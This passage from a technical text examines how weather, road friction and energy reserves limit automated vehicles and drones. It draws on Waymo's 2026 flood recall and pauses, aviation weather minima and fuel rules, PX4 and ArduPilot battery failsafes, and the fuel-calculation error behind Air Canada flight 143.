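Rain and snow also create false objects for lidar, because drops and flakes near the sensor reflect its pulses. Filters can remove these points, at the risk of removing small real objects too. Snow on the ground hides lane markings and curbs, which many vehicles match against a stored map to work out their position. (Dirt and ice on the sensors themselves are a separate problem, which the vehicle's self-checks have to catch.)

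Standing water is harder still. A sensor 2 m above the road views a puddle 30 m ahead at an angle of less than 4 degrees, and at that angle smooth water acts much like a mirror. Most of a lidar pulse bounces away from the sensor, and a camera records reflections of the sky and buildings. Even a vehicle that detects the water can't easily distinguish a depth of 5 cm from one of 60 cm. A detailed elevation map could help in principle, because the water's edge shows its level and the map shows how far the road dips below that. But the map would be wrong if the flood had washed away the pavement. AccuWeather lists this among the dangers of flooded roads, along with stalled vehicles hidden under water that looks shallow.

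### What weather does to grip

Engineers describe a tire's grip with a friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest horizontal force the tire can exert divided by the weight resting on it. It is typically roughly 0.7 on dry pavement, 0.4 on wet pavement and 0.1 on ice, but varies with the tire, the surface and the temperature.

Deeper water can separate the tire from the road completely, which is called hydroplaning. NASA's tire experiments in the 1960s produced a rule of thumb that hydroplaning begins at a speed in miles per hour of about 10.35 times the square root of the tire pressure in pounds per square inch, or about 62 mph at 36 psi. The rule applies when the water is too deep for the tread to clear, which happens in shallower water if the tires are worn.

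In a flood, a car can lose its grip at any speed, because water lifts it. If a car weighs 2,200 kg and has an underside of 8 square meters, it displaces 0.8 cubic meters of water when the water rises 10 cm above the underside. That water supports 800 kg, so the tires press on the road with over a third less force and lose the same share of their braking and steering force. At about 28 cm above the underside, the car floats, at least until water leaks in. A current can push the car sideways and carry it off in shallower water. The National Weather Service warns that 12 inches (30 cm) of rushing water is enough to carry away most cars.

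Ice is a different problem because a vehicle can seldom measure friction on the road ahead, and clear ice looks like wet pavement. A car can measure the friction when its wheels start to slip, but by then it is already on the ice. It can still warn the cars behind it.

### From sight distance to a speed limit

These effects combine in a single formula. A vehicle traveling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during its reaction time *t*, before the brakes take hold. Braking then has to remove its kinetic energy, ½*mv*². The largest braking force on a level road is μ*mg*, where *m* is the vehicle's mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Setting the force times the braking distance equal to the energy makes the mass cancel out, which leaves *v*²/(2μ*g*). The total stopping distance is

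*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2μ*g*).

A car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds covers 9 m before it starts to brake. It then needs another 23 m to stop on dry pavement, 41 m on wet pavement or 163 m on ice, for totals of about 32, 50 and 172 m. At that speed, the 150 m visibility limit in the earlier example would be ample on a wet road, even allowing for the gap between visibility and detection range, but inadequate on ice.

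To set a speed limit, engineers solve the same equation for *v*, using the range at which the vehicle reliably detects obstacles:

*v* = √((μ*gt*)² + 2μ*gd*) − μ*gt*.

| Detection range | Top speed, dry (μ = 0.7) | Top speed, wet (μ = 0.4) | Top speed, ice (μ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 38 mph | 30 mph | 16 mph |
| 50 m | 51 mph | 40 mph | 21 mph |
| 100 m | 76 mph | 58 mph | 30 mph |

Bad weather often reduces road grip and detection range at once. A car that goes from a dry road with 100 m of detection range to an icy one with 30 m would have to slow from 76 mph to 16 mph to be able to stop within that range.

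Overestimating friction also makes the formula's speed limit unsafe. Suppose a car detects obstacles at 50 m and drives at 40 mph, as the table allows on a wet road. If the road is actually icy, the car will still be moving at about 35 mph when it reaches the obstacle. A faster computer would barely help, since the car covers only 9 m during its reaction time. A cautious estimate of friction is therefore more important than a quick reaction, and when the temperature is near freezing, the car should use the estimate for ice.

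These speeds are upper bounds because the formula assumes a flat road, full braking and a stationary obstacle. A downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance, and two vehicles approaching each other in one lane need enough room for both to stop. Most important for this section, the formula also assumes that the vehicle will recognize the obstacle and stop for it. Slowing down gives a car more time to respond to a pedestrian in the rain, but it doesn't make deep floodwater safe to drive through.

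### The weather gate

A weather gate is the part of the pre-departure check that compares expected conditions with the vehicle's weather limits. Forecasts give hours of notice but little detail about individual streets. Official alerts are more specific. A flash flood watch from the National Weather Service means that conditions favor flooding, and a warning means that flooding is imminent or under way. Rain gauges, roadside sensors and the fleet's cars supply readings from particular places. If expected conditions come too close to a limit, the operator can close part of the map, lower the cars' top speed or pause the service.

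Waymo has described only in outline how it decides when weather should stop its service. It told CBS News that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather conditions, and told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that weather-service alerts are just one of several inputs. Futurism's *Christmas Break* reported, however, that a notice in Waymo's app on Christmas Day 2025 attributed a Bay Area pause to a flash flood warning. Guessing Headlights' *Another Week, Another Pause* reported Waymo's confirmation that service resumed the same day.

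The gate also needs a rule for reopening. Engadget reported that during the pause of November 18, 2026, Waymo's app told riders that service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear". Requiring both makes sense because an operator that looked only at the roads might restart the fleet in a lull between two bands of rain.

The size of the margin should depend on how accurate the forecast tends to be. Suppose the rainfall limit is 8 mm/h and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 mm/h. To keep the chance of exceeding the limit to 5%, the operator must refuse trips whenever the forecast is above about 3 mm/h (8 minus 1.64 × 3). The operator would therefore refuse a trip at a forecast of 5 mm/h, even though actual rainfall would stay within the limit 84% of the time. A better forecast or a vehicle with a higher limit would reduce these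 unnecessary refusals.

Real rainfall forecast errors do not follow a bell curve. A thunderstorm may be only a few kilometers wide, and a forecast can get its intensity right but its location wrong. If a storm drops 50 mm/h on a tenth of a city and leaves the rest dry, the citywide average is 5 mm/h, which is below a limit of 8 mm/h, but the cars under the storm are in rain more than six times the limit.

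Live readings can correct the forecast, but they arrive late. If a fleet needs 40 minutes to finish its current rides and park, the operator has to decide whether to suspend service 40 minutes before the streets flood, when there may be nothing yet to measure. A car can warn the others about deep water only after finding it. An operator that takes some cars off the road as a precaution also has fewer to report on street conditions.

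Rainfall is only an indirect measure of flooding, which also depends on drains, tides and the shape of the ground. The Los Angeles Times reported that San Francisco was preparing for unusually high tides as well as rain in Thanksgiving week. Some floods are not caused by weather. When The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood from a burst water main, the company did not answer. A weather limit would not stop service during such a flood, so the car itself has to be able to refuse to drive.

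### The San Antonio flood and the recall

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might be unable to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

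Waymo probably had notice of the flood risk in this case. The San Antonio area had two flash flood warnings that day, both tagged "considerable", and its airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect*. It is unclear whether either warning covered the car's location at the time, but a cautious gate would probably have stopped service in at least part of the city.

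The car's response is more troubling because its sensors had detected the water. Waymo described the defect as one in which a car on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane. It left the form's space for the cause blank. At least two explanations are possible, and they would need different repairs. The software may have classified the water as passable, or it may have treated slowing as a sufficient response to any doubtful surface, as it often is for rain or gravel.

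On April 24, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles that had the company's fifth- or sixth-generation driving system and could operate without a driver. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, as one would expect when every car runs the same software.

Waymo had already applied an interim remedy on the day of the accident. It narrowed the ODD, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The filing mentions no change to what a car does when it meets water, although Engadget later called the fix a software update. A car that met water despite the new restrictions would presumably have behaved as before.

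NHTSA accepted the recall, but its letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), listed the remedy as not supplied and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. No such report was publicly known by early December 2026, though Waymo may have filed one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) does describe the remedy for Waymo's later recall over freeway construction zones, which included software to recognize the zones better and reduce speed in them, along with operational changes. An equivalent remedy for floods would have to make the car stop before reaching water it can't cross.

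Stopping can also cause problems. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* cites witnesses who said a Waymo car blocked traffic in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. This looks like a false refusal, although those drivers may have been in shallower water or may have taken a risk that a robotaxi shouldn't. A car that can't measure depth will sometimes stop for water it could cross and sometimes enter water that is too deep, and a stricter limit makes the second mistake less common but the first more common.

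### Atlanta and the six-city pause

The interim remedy was tested on May 20, when more than 2 inches (50 mm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty car entered a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour before Waymo recovered it, Quartz (2026) reported. The water came almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo said that this was the only car in the city that needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had temporary trouble.

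There was no official alert before the flooding, so one input to the gate gave no warning. That doesn't explain why the live readings, which are supposed to cover exactly this case, failed to stop the fleet sooner, or why cars drove into water that was in front of them.

An Atlanta Journal-Constitution videographer was riding in another Waymo car that afternoon, and it got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church parking lot, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, according to the passenger, and took 5 to 10 minutes to get out. Under a bridge, it then took the lane with more water while other cars were passing more easily in the lane to its left. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

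If the passenger's account is right, the second of those episodes differed from the defect described in the recall. The car in San Antonio detected the water and slowed, but this one didn't slow, which suggests that it either missed the water or misjudged it. A repair that made cars stop for water they had detected would not have helped. The car's plan for escaping the weather also failed in the parking lot, where it led the car into the hazard it was meant to avoid.

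By May 25 Waymo had suspended service in six cities (Atlanta, Nashville, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio) and was still working on software updates for flooded roads, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo resumed rides in Atlanta after a week, and by then it had restored service in the other cities, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return premature and said regulators should require companies to demonstrate safe performance in bad weather before they operate. Her profession gives her an interest in the matter, but the request is reasonable. Waymo said it aims to resume "as soon as it's safe and reliable" but did not say what test the cars had passed.

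### San Francisco in November

Waymo had monitored the Bay Area storm of November 18 for hours, reduced the number of cars on the road and stayed in touch with emergency managers, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain that day, close to its average for all of November. The city's mayor said at least five Waymo cars still got stuck on flooded streets. One rider sat at a flooded intersection for half an hour before remote staff moved the car to the right-hand lane.

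Waymo could blame the missing alert in Atlanta, but in San Francisco it had the information and chose to cut the fleet rather than stop it. A smaller fleet means fewer stranded cars, but each remaining car faces the same water. Waymo didn't stop the service until about 11 a.m., CBS News reported. By then, according to Engadget, videos on X showed a car stopped in a flooded crosswalk. Five days later, Waymo stopped the service before the next storms arrived.

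| Pause began | Place | What prompted it | Return of rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning | Same day |
| Late April 2026 | San Antonio | Car carried into a creek | By late May |
| May 20–21, 2026 | Atlanta | Cars stuck in floodwater | May 27 |
| May 22, 2026 | Texas cities | Forecast of severe weather | By late May |
| November 18, 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Heavy rain and flooded streets | November 19 |
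| November 23, 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of heavy rain and flooding | Gradual return planned |

Three of these six pauses followed an alert or a forecast, and the other three came after cars were already in trouble. The dates suggest Waymo becomes more cautious after each failure, but six events are too few to establish a pattern, and the storms differed in severity.

Pausing rides also doesn't always take the cars off the road. Some Waymo cars drove without passengers on the night of November 18 to reach charging stations, Infobae reported, and in San Antonio cars operated for part of May without serving riders. Pausing only the rides protects passengers but not the car or anyone near it. A weather limit should therefore specify whether it applies to all driving or only to paid trips.

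### Rain and snow in current service

Robotaxi companies now keep operating in ordinary rain. Waymo says that its cars can handle heavy rain but that it may pause service when rain is intense or flash flooding is possible. Its work on snow is less advanced. The company launched in Denver in September 2026 and was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions in late November, according to the Los Angeles Times, which adds that Waymo's new Ojai taxis are built to cope better with bad weather. Until that testing is complete, Waymo presumably has to pause its Denver service in such conditions, and the pauses will be frequent in winter.

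Driverless trucks have a smaller safety margin because they travel faster and brake less well. The US brake standard allows a typical loaded truck tractor 250 feet (76 m) to stop from 60 mph on a dry road. In the braking part of the formula, those figures give an effective friction coefficient of about 0.48, so a truck that only just meets the standard stops on dry pavement about as well as a car does on wet pavement. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1 and the same half-second reaction time, any vehicle at 65 mph would need about 445 m to stop, which is farther than most automotive sensors can detect an obstacle. A truck could slow down to shorten that distance, but at 25 mph on an interstate it would endanger the traffic behind it.

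Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, starting in good weather and leaving rain for later. For human truckers, US federal regulations set no numerical weather limits. They require drivers to slow down when snow, ice, fog or rain reduces visibility or traction, and to stop if conditions become "sufficiently dangerous". A person can apply that standard by judgment, but for an automated truck somebody has to convert it into figures for visibility, friction and wind, which is most of the difficulty.

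### Aviation's weather minima

Aviation has long expressed its weather limits as numbers. These weather minima set the lowest visibility and the shortest distance from cloud allowed for each kind of flight. The simplest apply under visual flight rules, which cover pilots who avoid other aircraft and the ground by looking out of the window. In most US controlled airspace below 10,000 feet, these pilots need at least 3 statute miles (4.8 km) of visibility and must stay at least 500 feet below clouds, 1,000 feet above them and 2,000 feet to the side.

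The reasoning resembles the sight-distance formula, but uses time to turn away instead of distance to stop. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 250 knots each, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet, cover the required 3 miles of visibility in about 19 seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to spot another aircraft, recognize the danger and move out of its way. The real margin is smaller than the difference between these times, because a pilot who can see a hill 3 miles away may not notice a small airplane at that distance. Above 10,000 feet, where aircraft may fly faster, the required visibility rises to 5 miles.

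Small drones in the United States have the same 3-mile visibility minimum, measured from the control station, and must stay at least 500 feet below clouds and 2,000 feet to the side of them. At the maximum permitted speed of 100 mph, a drone would take 108 seconds to fly 3 miles, and its pilot would lose sight of it long before then. The minimum is stricter than the drone's own navigation requires because its main purpose is to let the pilot see other aircraft coming. Because the same minimum applies to every flight, a drone inspecting a roof from 30 m away has to stay on the ground when haze reduces visibility to 2 miles, unless the operator obtains a waiver.

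Pilots flying by instruments may enter cloud, within limits that depend on the equipment and the runway. On a standard precision approach, a pilot typically descends to 200 feet and must see the runway environment by then to land, with visibility of at least about half a mile. When planning the flight, the pilot generally has to name an alternate airport unless forecasts for the destination, from an hour before arrival to an hour after, show a cloud base of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least 3 miles. Those thresholds are ten times the landing minimum for cloud and about six times the minimum for visibility. If the forecast is worse, the flight can still depart with an alternate named. A robotaxi operator could similarly refuse trips in doubtful weather unless the route passes dry places to stop, which the car in the Atlanta parking lot didn't have.

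As with a car at the curb, airline weather limits are stricter before starting, when refusing is easy. If the reported weather is below the minimum, the crew generally may not begin the final part of an approach. If such a report arrives after they have begun, they may continue down to the decision height and judge the conditions themselves.

Icing rules come closest to an ODD in the engineering sense. Ice changes a wing's shape, which reduces lift and adds drag, so an airplane needs specific approval to fly in known icing conditions. For large airplanes, the traditional US certification standard defines those conditions by temperature, the amount of liquid water in the cloud and droplet size, with average diameters up to about 0.05 millimeters. On October 31, 1994, an ATR 72 airliner near Roselawn, Indiana, flew in freezing drizzle and rain with much larger drops. Ice formed behind the inflatable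 strips meant to remove it, the crew lost control, and all 68 people on board died. The airplane was approved for flight in icing, but not with drops of that size, and the crew had no reliable way to measure them.

US regulators added large drops to the standard two decades later. Manufacturers of the new airplane types most at risk can now choose whether the approval covers all large-drop conditions, a defined part of them, or none. They must prove that the airplane is safe in the conditions they include. For those they exclude, they must show that the crew can detect the conditions and that the airplane can fly safely while leaving them. The San Antonio car would have failed that requirement because it detected the water and then drove farther in. A comparable rule for robotaxis would require a developer who excludes floodwater from the ODD to demonstrate that the car can detect a flood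 and stop before reaching it, on a wet road at the posted speed.

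## Fuel and battery limits

A vehicle can be within all its weather limits and still run out of energy on the way. A headwind lengthens a flight, and cold reduces the energy a battery can deliver. The pre-departure check therefore has to compare the energy on board with the energy the trip will take in the expected conditions.

### The energy rule

A vehicle should depart only if

*U* ≥ *T* + *D* + *R*,

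where *U* is the usable energy on board, *T* is the energy for the trip, *D* is the energy for a diversion to another safe stopping place, and *R* is a reserve for anything the plan didn't foresee.

Usable energy is less than the figure on the battery's label. It can be estimated as

*U* = *C* × *a* × *k* × (*s* − *e*).

Here *C* is the capacity when new, *a* is the share that remains after aging, *k* is the share available at the current temperature, *s* is the charge shown on the gauge, and *e* is an allowance for gauge error.

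For example, a delivery drone might have a 300 Wh battery that has lost 10% of its capacity with age. The gauge reads 100%, and the operator allows for an error of 5 percentage points. In mild weather, the usable energy is 300 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 257 Wh. If the battery delivers only 85% of that near freezing, the usable energy falls to about 218 Wh.

The customer is 6 km away. The drone flies at 15 m/s relative to the air and uses 600 W, so in still air the round trip takes 800 seconds and 133 Wh. Takeoffs and landings add 20 Wh, the diversion 30 Wh and the reserve 50 Wh, for a total of 233 Wh. (All these figures are illustrative.)

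Now suppose the drone has an 8 m/s headwind on the way out. Its ground speed is 7 m/s going out and 23 m/s returning. The tailwind doesn't make up for the headwind, because the drone spends 14 minutes flying against the wind and only 4 minutes with it. The flight takes 40% longer than in still air, and the total energy requirement rises to 286 Wh.

| Conditions | Usable energy | Energy required | Decision |
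|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, no wind | 257 Wh | 233 Wh | Go |
| Mild, 8 m/s wind | 257 Wh | 286 Wh | No go |
| Near freezing, no wind | 218 Wh | 233 Wh | No go |
| Near freezing, 8 m/s wind | 218 Wh | 286 Wh | No go |

Either the wind or the cold alone is enough to ground the drone. An operator who used the battery's labeled capacity of 300 Wh would have approved all four flights.

The effect of wind also grows quickly with wind speed. At wind speed *w* and airspeed *v*, a round trip along the wind takes 1/(1 − (*w*/*v*)²) times as long as in still air. For this drone, a 12 m/s wind would nearly triple the flying time.

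Large allowances for error cause false refusals, in which an aircraft turns down flights it could complete safely. Suppose the battery gauge, the wind forecast and the estimate of power use could each be wrong by 15 Wh. Covering the worst case for all three takes 45 Wh, but if the errors are independent, their typical combined size is only 15 × √3, or about 26 Wh. A delivery company has an incentive to use the smaller allowance because it permits more flights. That allowance is safe only if the errors are independent, and a cold front can bring stronger winds than forecast and weaken the battery at the same time.

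### Aviation's reserves

The US federal regulation *§ 91.151 Fuel requirements for flight in VFR conditions* requires airplanes flying under visual flight rules to carry enough fuel to reach the first intended landing and then fly for another 30 minutes by day or 45 minutes at night. Helicopters need a 20-minute reserve. The pilot must account for wind and forecast weather.

The rule for instrument flight, eCFR's *§ 91.167 Fuel requirements for flight in IFR conditions*, contains all three terms of the inequality. An airplane must carry enough fuel to complete the flight to its destination, continue to an alternate airport, and then fly for another 45 minutes. A legal interpretation by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, confirms that the first part means enough fuel to land at the destination before flying to the alternate. Fuel for the alternate is not required if the destination has an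 instrument approach and its forecast meets the cloud and visibility thresholds described in the previous section.

A reserve set in minutes gives the same flying time in any airplane. One that burns 10 gallons an hour needs 5 gallons for a 30-minute reserve by day and 7.5 gallons for a 45-minute reserve at night, whatever the size of its tanks. But a reserve of 20% battery charge gives less flying time when the battery is old or the load is heavy.

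Neither rule mentions gauge error. If the gauge in that airplane reads 5 gallons too high, the pilot can take off believing the day reserve is on board when there is none. The visual rule also applies only to beginning a flight, so a pilot who meets unexpected headwinds is allowed to use the reserve. US rules for small drones set no number of minutes and require only enough power for the intended operating time.

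### The point of no return

An aircraft's point of no return is the farthest point from which it can turn back and still arrive with its reserve intact. If *t* is the flying time available after setting aside the reserve, and the ground speeds are *O* outbound and *H* homebound, the distance to that point is

*d* = *t* × *OH*/(*O* + *H*).

With 100 Wh set aside for the reserve, the diversion, and the takeoffs and landings, the drone can cruise for about 15.7 minutes in mild weather. In still air, its point of no return is 7.0 km away, beyond the customer. In the 8 m/s wind, that point is 5.0 km away, and the drone would pass it before making the delivery.

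The distance is the same whether the drone meets the headwind on the way out or on the way back, but the charge at that point is very different. With the headwind first, the drone gets there after 12 minutes and has used about half its usable energy. With the tailwind first, it gets there in under 4 minutes with more than 80% left, so someone watching only the battery gauge would see no reason to turn around.

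The point of no return also moves during the flight. If the drone uses 660 W instead of 600 W, perhaps because the parcel is heavier than the customer declared, the point moves in from 5.0 km to 4.6 km. A drone that relied on its pre-takeoff calculation would fly past it. The software therefore has to keep checking, using the measured power use and wind, whether the remaining energy covers the trip to the best landing place within reach plus the reserve. Once the aircraft has passed the point of no return, that place must lie ahead or to the side, so someone must have chosen it in advance.

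### How drone autopilots enforce the limit

PX4 is an open-source autopilot program for drones. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes three stages of battery protection. Before takeoff, the software will not arm the motors if the charge is below a minimum, which by default is the "critical" level. In flight, with the recommended setting, it sends the drone home when the charge reaches the critical level or when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to return. If the charge falls to a lower "emergency" level, the drone lands where it is.

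The return calculation includes the climb, descent and landing as well as the distance. The software multiplies the estimated time by a safety factor and adds a fixed margin. Suppose the factor is 1.1, the margin is 100 seconds, and the sample drone is 5 km from home with an 8 m/s headwind on the way back. The cruise home takes 714 seconds, so, ignoring the climb and descent, the drone should turn around when it has 886 seconds of flight left. If the estimate left out the wind, the drone would turn around with only 467 seconds left and come down well short of home.

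If PX4 can't estimate the remaining flight time, it never triggers the distance-based return and doesn't warn the operator. This can happen when the battery's capacity is unset, as it is by default, or when there is no valid home position. The fixed charge levels still work in these cases, but they don't account for distance.

ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes a simpler arrangement that uses only fixed thresholds. The failsafe triggers when the voltage stays below a set value (10.5 volts by default) for 10 seconds, or when the remaining capacity falls below a chosen amount (the suggested value is 20% of the total). The recommended action is to return to the launch point, and a second, lower threshold can make the drone land. If the drone's position estimate isn't good enough for it to return, it lands at once.

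A fixed battery threshold can leave a drone short of home on long flights. A manual from the delivery company DroneUp has the drone turn back when 30% of its energy remains and land in place at 11%. On the sample drone's aged battery, the 19 points in between amount to 51 Wh, enough to fly 4.6 km in still air but only 2.2 km against an 8 m/s wind. If it turned back 6 km from home into that wind, it would land almost 4 km short. DroneUp's system also compares the remaining flight time with an estimate of the time needed, which should catch the problem earlier if both figures are right.

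A forced landing is safe only if the ground below is suitable. The basic landing action in both programs brings the drone down at its current position, which could be over a lake or a highway. A pilot can take back control and steer for the shore, and PX4 normally pauses for a few seconds before acting to allow this. Intervening works only if someone is watching and the battery has enough charge left. PX4 can also head for the nearest of several landing points chosen before the flight. A route over water needs such points, and the drone has to turn toward one long before it reaches the emergency battery level.

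One protection can also interfere with another. When two apply at once, PX4 carries out the more severe action. A drone returning home with a low battery would therefore land on the spot if it lost its data link and the operator had chosen "land" as the response to link loss.

### Estimating the charge

All these triggers depend on an estimate, because nothing on the drone measures the remaining energy directly. The simplest method compares the battery's voltage with its voltage when full and when empty. But voltage falls whenever the motors draw more current. PX4's *Battery Estimation Tuning (Power Setup)* gives a typical internal resistance of 5 milliohms per cell, so a current of 60 amps lowers each cell's voltage by 0.3 volts. With "full" set at 4.05 volts and "empty" at 3.5, that drop looks like the loss of more than half the charge, even though most of the voltage returns when the motors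 slow down.

Software can correct for this if it knows the current and the internal resistance, which changes with temperature and age. It can also add up the current over time to work out how much charge the motors have used. This measures consumption accurately but not the starting charge, so an error at takeoff would persist through the flight. PX4 therefore combines the two methods and relies more on voltage as the battery empties. PX4 recommends entering about 90% of the advertised capacity, since too high a figure can make the estimate drop suddenly.

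Even the corrected estimates can be badly wrong. In *Battery State Estimation Not Working*, a post on PX4's forum, a user who had tried both corrections reported that the displayed charge fell from over 90% to under 10% within seconds of full throttle, although the voltage dropped only from 12.0 to 11.6 V. On a drone with DroneUp's thresholds, that reading would force a landing with a nearly full battery. A single post can't show how common the fault is, but some experienced users distrust capacity estimates. MethodicConfigurator's *08_batt1.param*, a set of ArduPilot settings for a large drone, turns off the capacity triggers with the comment "too unreliable" and uses only load-corrected voltage.

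Underestimating the remaining energy leads to a missed delivery or an unnecessary landing. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because the vehicle can leave without enough energy and the shortage then goes unnoticed.

### Air Canada flight 143

On July 23, 1983, an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel at altitude between Ottawa and Edmonton. Its crew had checked the fuel before leaving Montreal and again in Ottawa. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) explains how both checks failed.

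The unit that ran the aircraft's fuel gauges had a faulty channel. A technician in Edmonton had restored the display by switching that channel off at its circuit breaker, so the gauges worked when the aircraft arrived in Montreal. A technician there switched the channel back on for a test, and the gauges went blank. The fueller's arrival distracted him, and he forgot to switch the channel off again. Air Canada's rules on departing with broken equipment prohibited a flight with all the gauges blank, but the captain came to believe he could go if the crew measured the fuel by hand.

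Technicians measured the depth of fuel in the wing tanks with calibrated sticks and used tables to convert the depth to 7,682 liters. The crew should then have multiplied by about 0.8 to get the weight in kilograms, but the fueller gave them 1.77, which converts liters to pounds. That number was correct for most of Air Canada's aircraft, but the 767 was new to the fleet and its fuel figures were in kilograms.

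| Step | Montreal calculation | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the tanks | 7,682 L | 7,682 L |
| Weight of that fuel | 13,597 "kg" (really pounds) | 6,180 kg |
| Shortfall from the required 22,300 kg | 8,703 "kg" | 16,120 kg |
| Fuel to add | 4,916 L | 20,036 L |

The fueller rounded the amount up to 5,000 liters. The crew calculated that the aircraft then had 22,447 kg of fuel on board, just over the minimum, so it passed the energy test. It actually had about 10,200 kg, less than half of what it needed.

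In Ottawa, technicians measured 11,430 liters of fuel. The captain multiplied by 1.78, which the fueller had supplied, and got more than 20,000. This was about what he expected after the short flight from Montreal, and he accepted it. The second check used a new measurement but repeated the earlier mistake, so its agreement with the first was falsely reassuring.

Because the gauges were blank, the crew also could not notice the shortage in flight. The first sign was a low fuel pressure warning at 41,000 feet, 120 miles from Winnipeg. Both engines stopped within minutes. The captain, an experienced glider pilot, landed the aircraft without power on a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba. The FAA's *Air Canada Flight 143, C-GAUN* records no injuries to the 69 people on board or to anyone on the ground.

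Lockwood called it "simplistic and inaccurate" to blame the accident on a metric mix-up alone. Air Canada had not trained the crew or the technicians to do the conversion, and had not clearly assigned the job to anyone. The fueller and the captain who had prepared the same aircraft in Edmonton that morning got the calculation right, so staff were capable of doing it.

A larger reserve would not have prevented this. Margins cover small errors, such as a gauge that is 5% off, but the crew's figure was 2.2 times the true one. To catch a mistake of that size, someone has to compare the result with a fact that doesn't depend on the same calculation. Jet fuel floats on water, for instance, and a liter of water weighs 1 kg, so 7,682 liters of fuel cannot weigh 13,597 kg. Software could apply that test in an instant, provided an engineer had thought to include it. (Cross-checks between sensors, which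 serve the same purpose, belong to the next section.)

### Robotaxis and trucks

Some Waymo robotaxis ran out of power and had to be towed after the fireworks in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The cars had become stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymo cars were stuck there, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reported around a dozen.

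The cars had probably judged the distance to a charger correctly. But a stationary robotaxi still powers its computers, sensors and air conditioning, so its energy use in a traffic jam depends on how long it waits. Suppose these systems draw 3 kW and a moving car uses 0.3 kWh per mile in total. A car with 5 kWh left could drive almost 17 miles to a depot on a clear road, but in a jam it would run out of power after 1 hour and 40 minutes. One driver was stuck in the Presidio for two hours, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*. A robotaxi's reserve should therefore include an allowance for standing still, measured in hours, much as an airplane's fuel reserve includes minutes of extra flying time.

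An automated car also needs enough power for a safe stop. Braking to a halt takes little energy, but afterward the car may have to keep its hazard lights on, unlock its doors for passengers and stay in contact with remote staff until help arrives. A car that runs out of charge in a traffic lane can't move aside for an ambulance, even if the road ahead has cleared.

Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion and that it was always looking for ways to handle major disruptions better. Its statement didn't say at what charge a car stops taking rides, or how much charge it reserves for delays and a safe stop. Little seems to be public about the reserves of other robotaxi fleets either. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, afterward wrote to California's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough", KQED reported.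 A required minimum reserve would be a fairly simple rule to add, since the operator already records every car's charge.

Driverless truck companies also seem to publish little on this, though fuel is a looser limit for a diesel truck. A truck that carries 200 gallons and gets 7 miles to the gallon can cover 1,400 miles, nearly six times the distance from Dallas to Houston. It is more likely to run short because of a leak or a fueling mistake than because of a headwind. But a full tank doesn't guarantee that, if the engine stops, the truck will have enough stored electricity and air pressure to steer, brake and run its computers until it reaches the shoulder.

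For electric fleets, energy limits can conflict with weather limits, as when Waymo's empty cars had to drive to charging stations during the November 18 storm. An operator that expects to pause for a storm should charge its cars beforehand so they can stay parked until it passes.

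## How a vehicle checks its own sensors and perception

A limit on weather or fuel protects a vehicle only if the measurements used to apply it are right. The crew of Air Canada flight 143 applied the fuel rule to a wrong figure, and a robotaxi with frost on its cameras could make the same mistake with a visibility rule. A vehicle therefore also needs limits on the condition of its own sensors. It can test whether each device works, whether the devices agree, and whether its software is interpreting their data correctly.

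### Testing each device

When a vehicle powers up, its computers and sensors test themselves. A computer writes patterns to its memory and reads them back. Some accelerometers use a small electric force to push the internal weight that responds to motion, then check that the reading changes by the right amount. This tests the moving part as well as the electronics, but few sensors have an equivalent. A camera, for example, can't generate a known scene to photograph.

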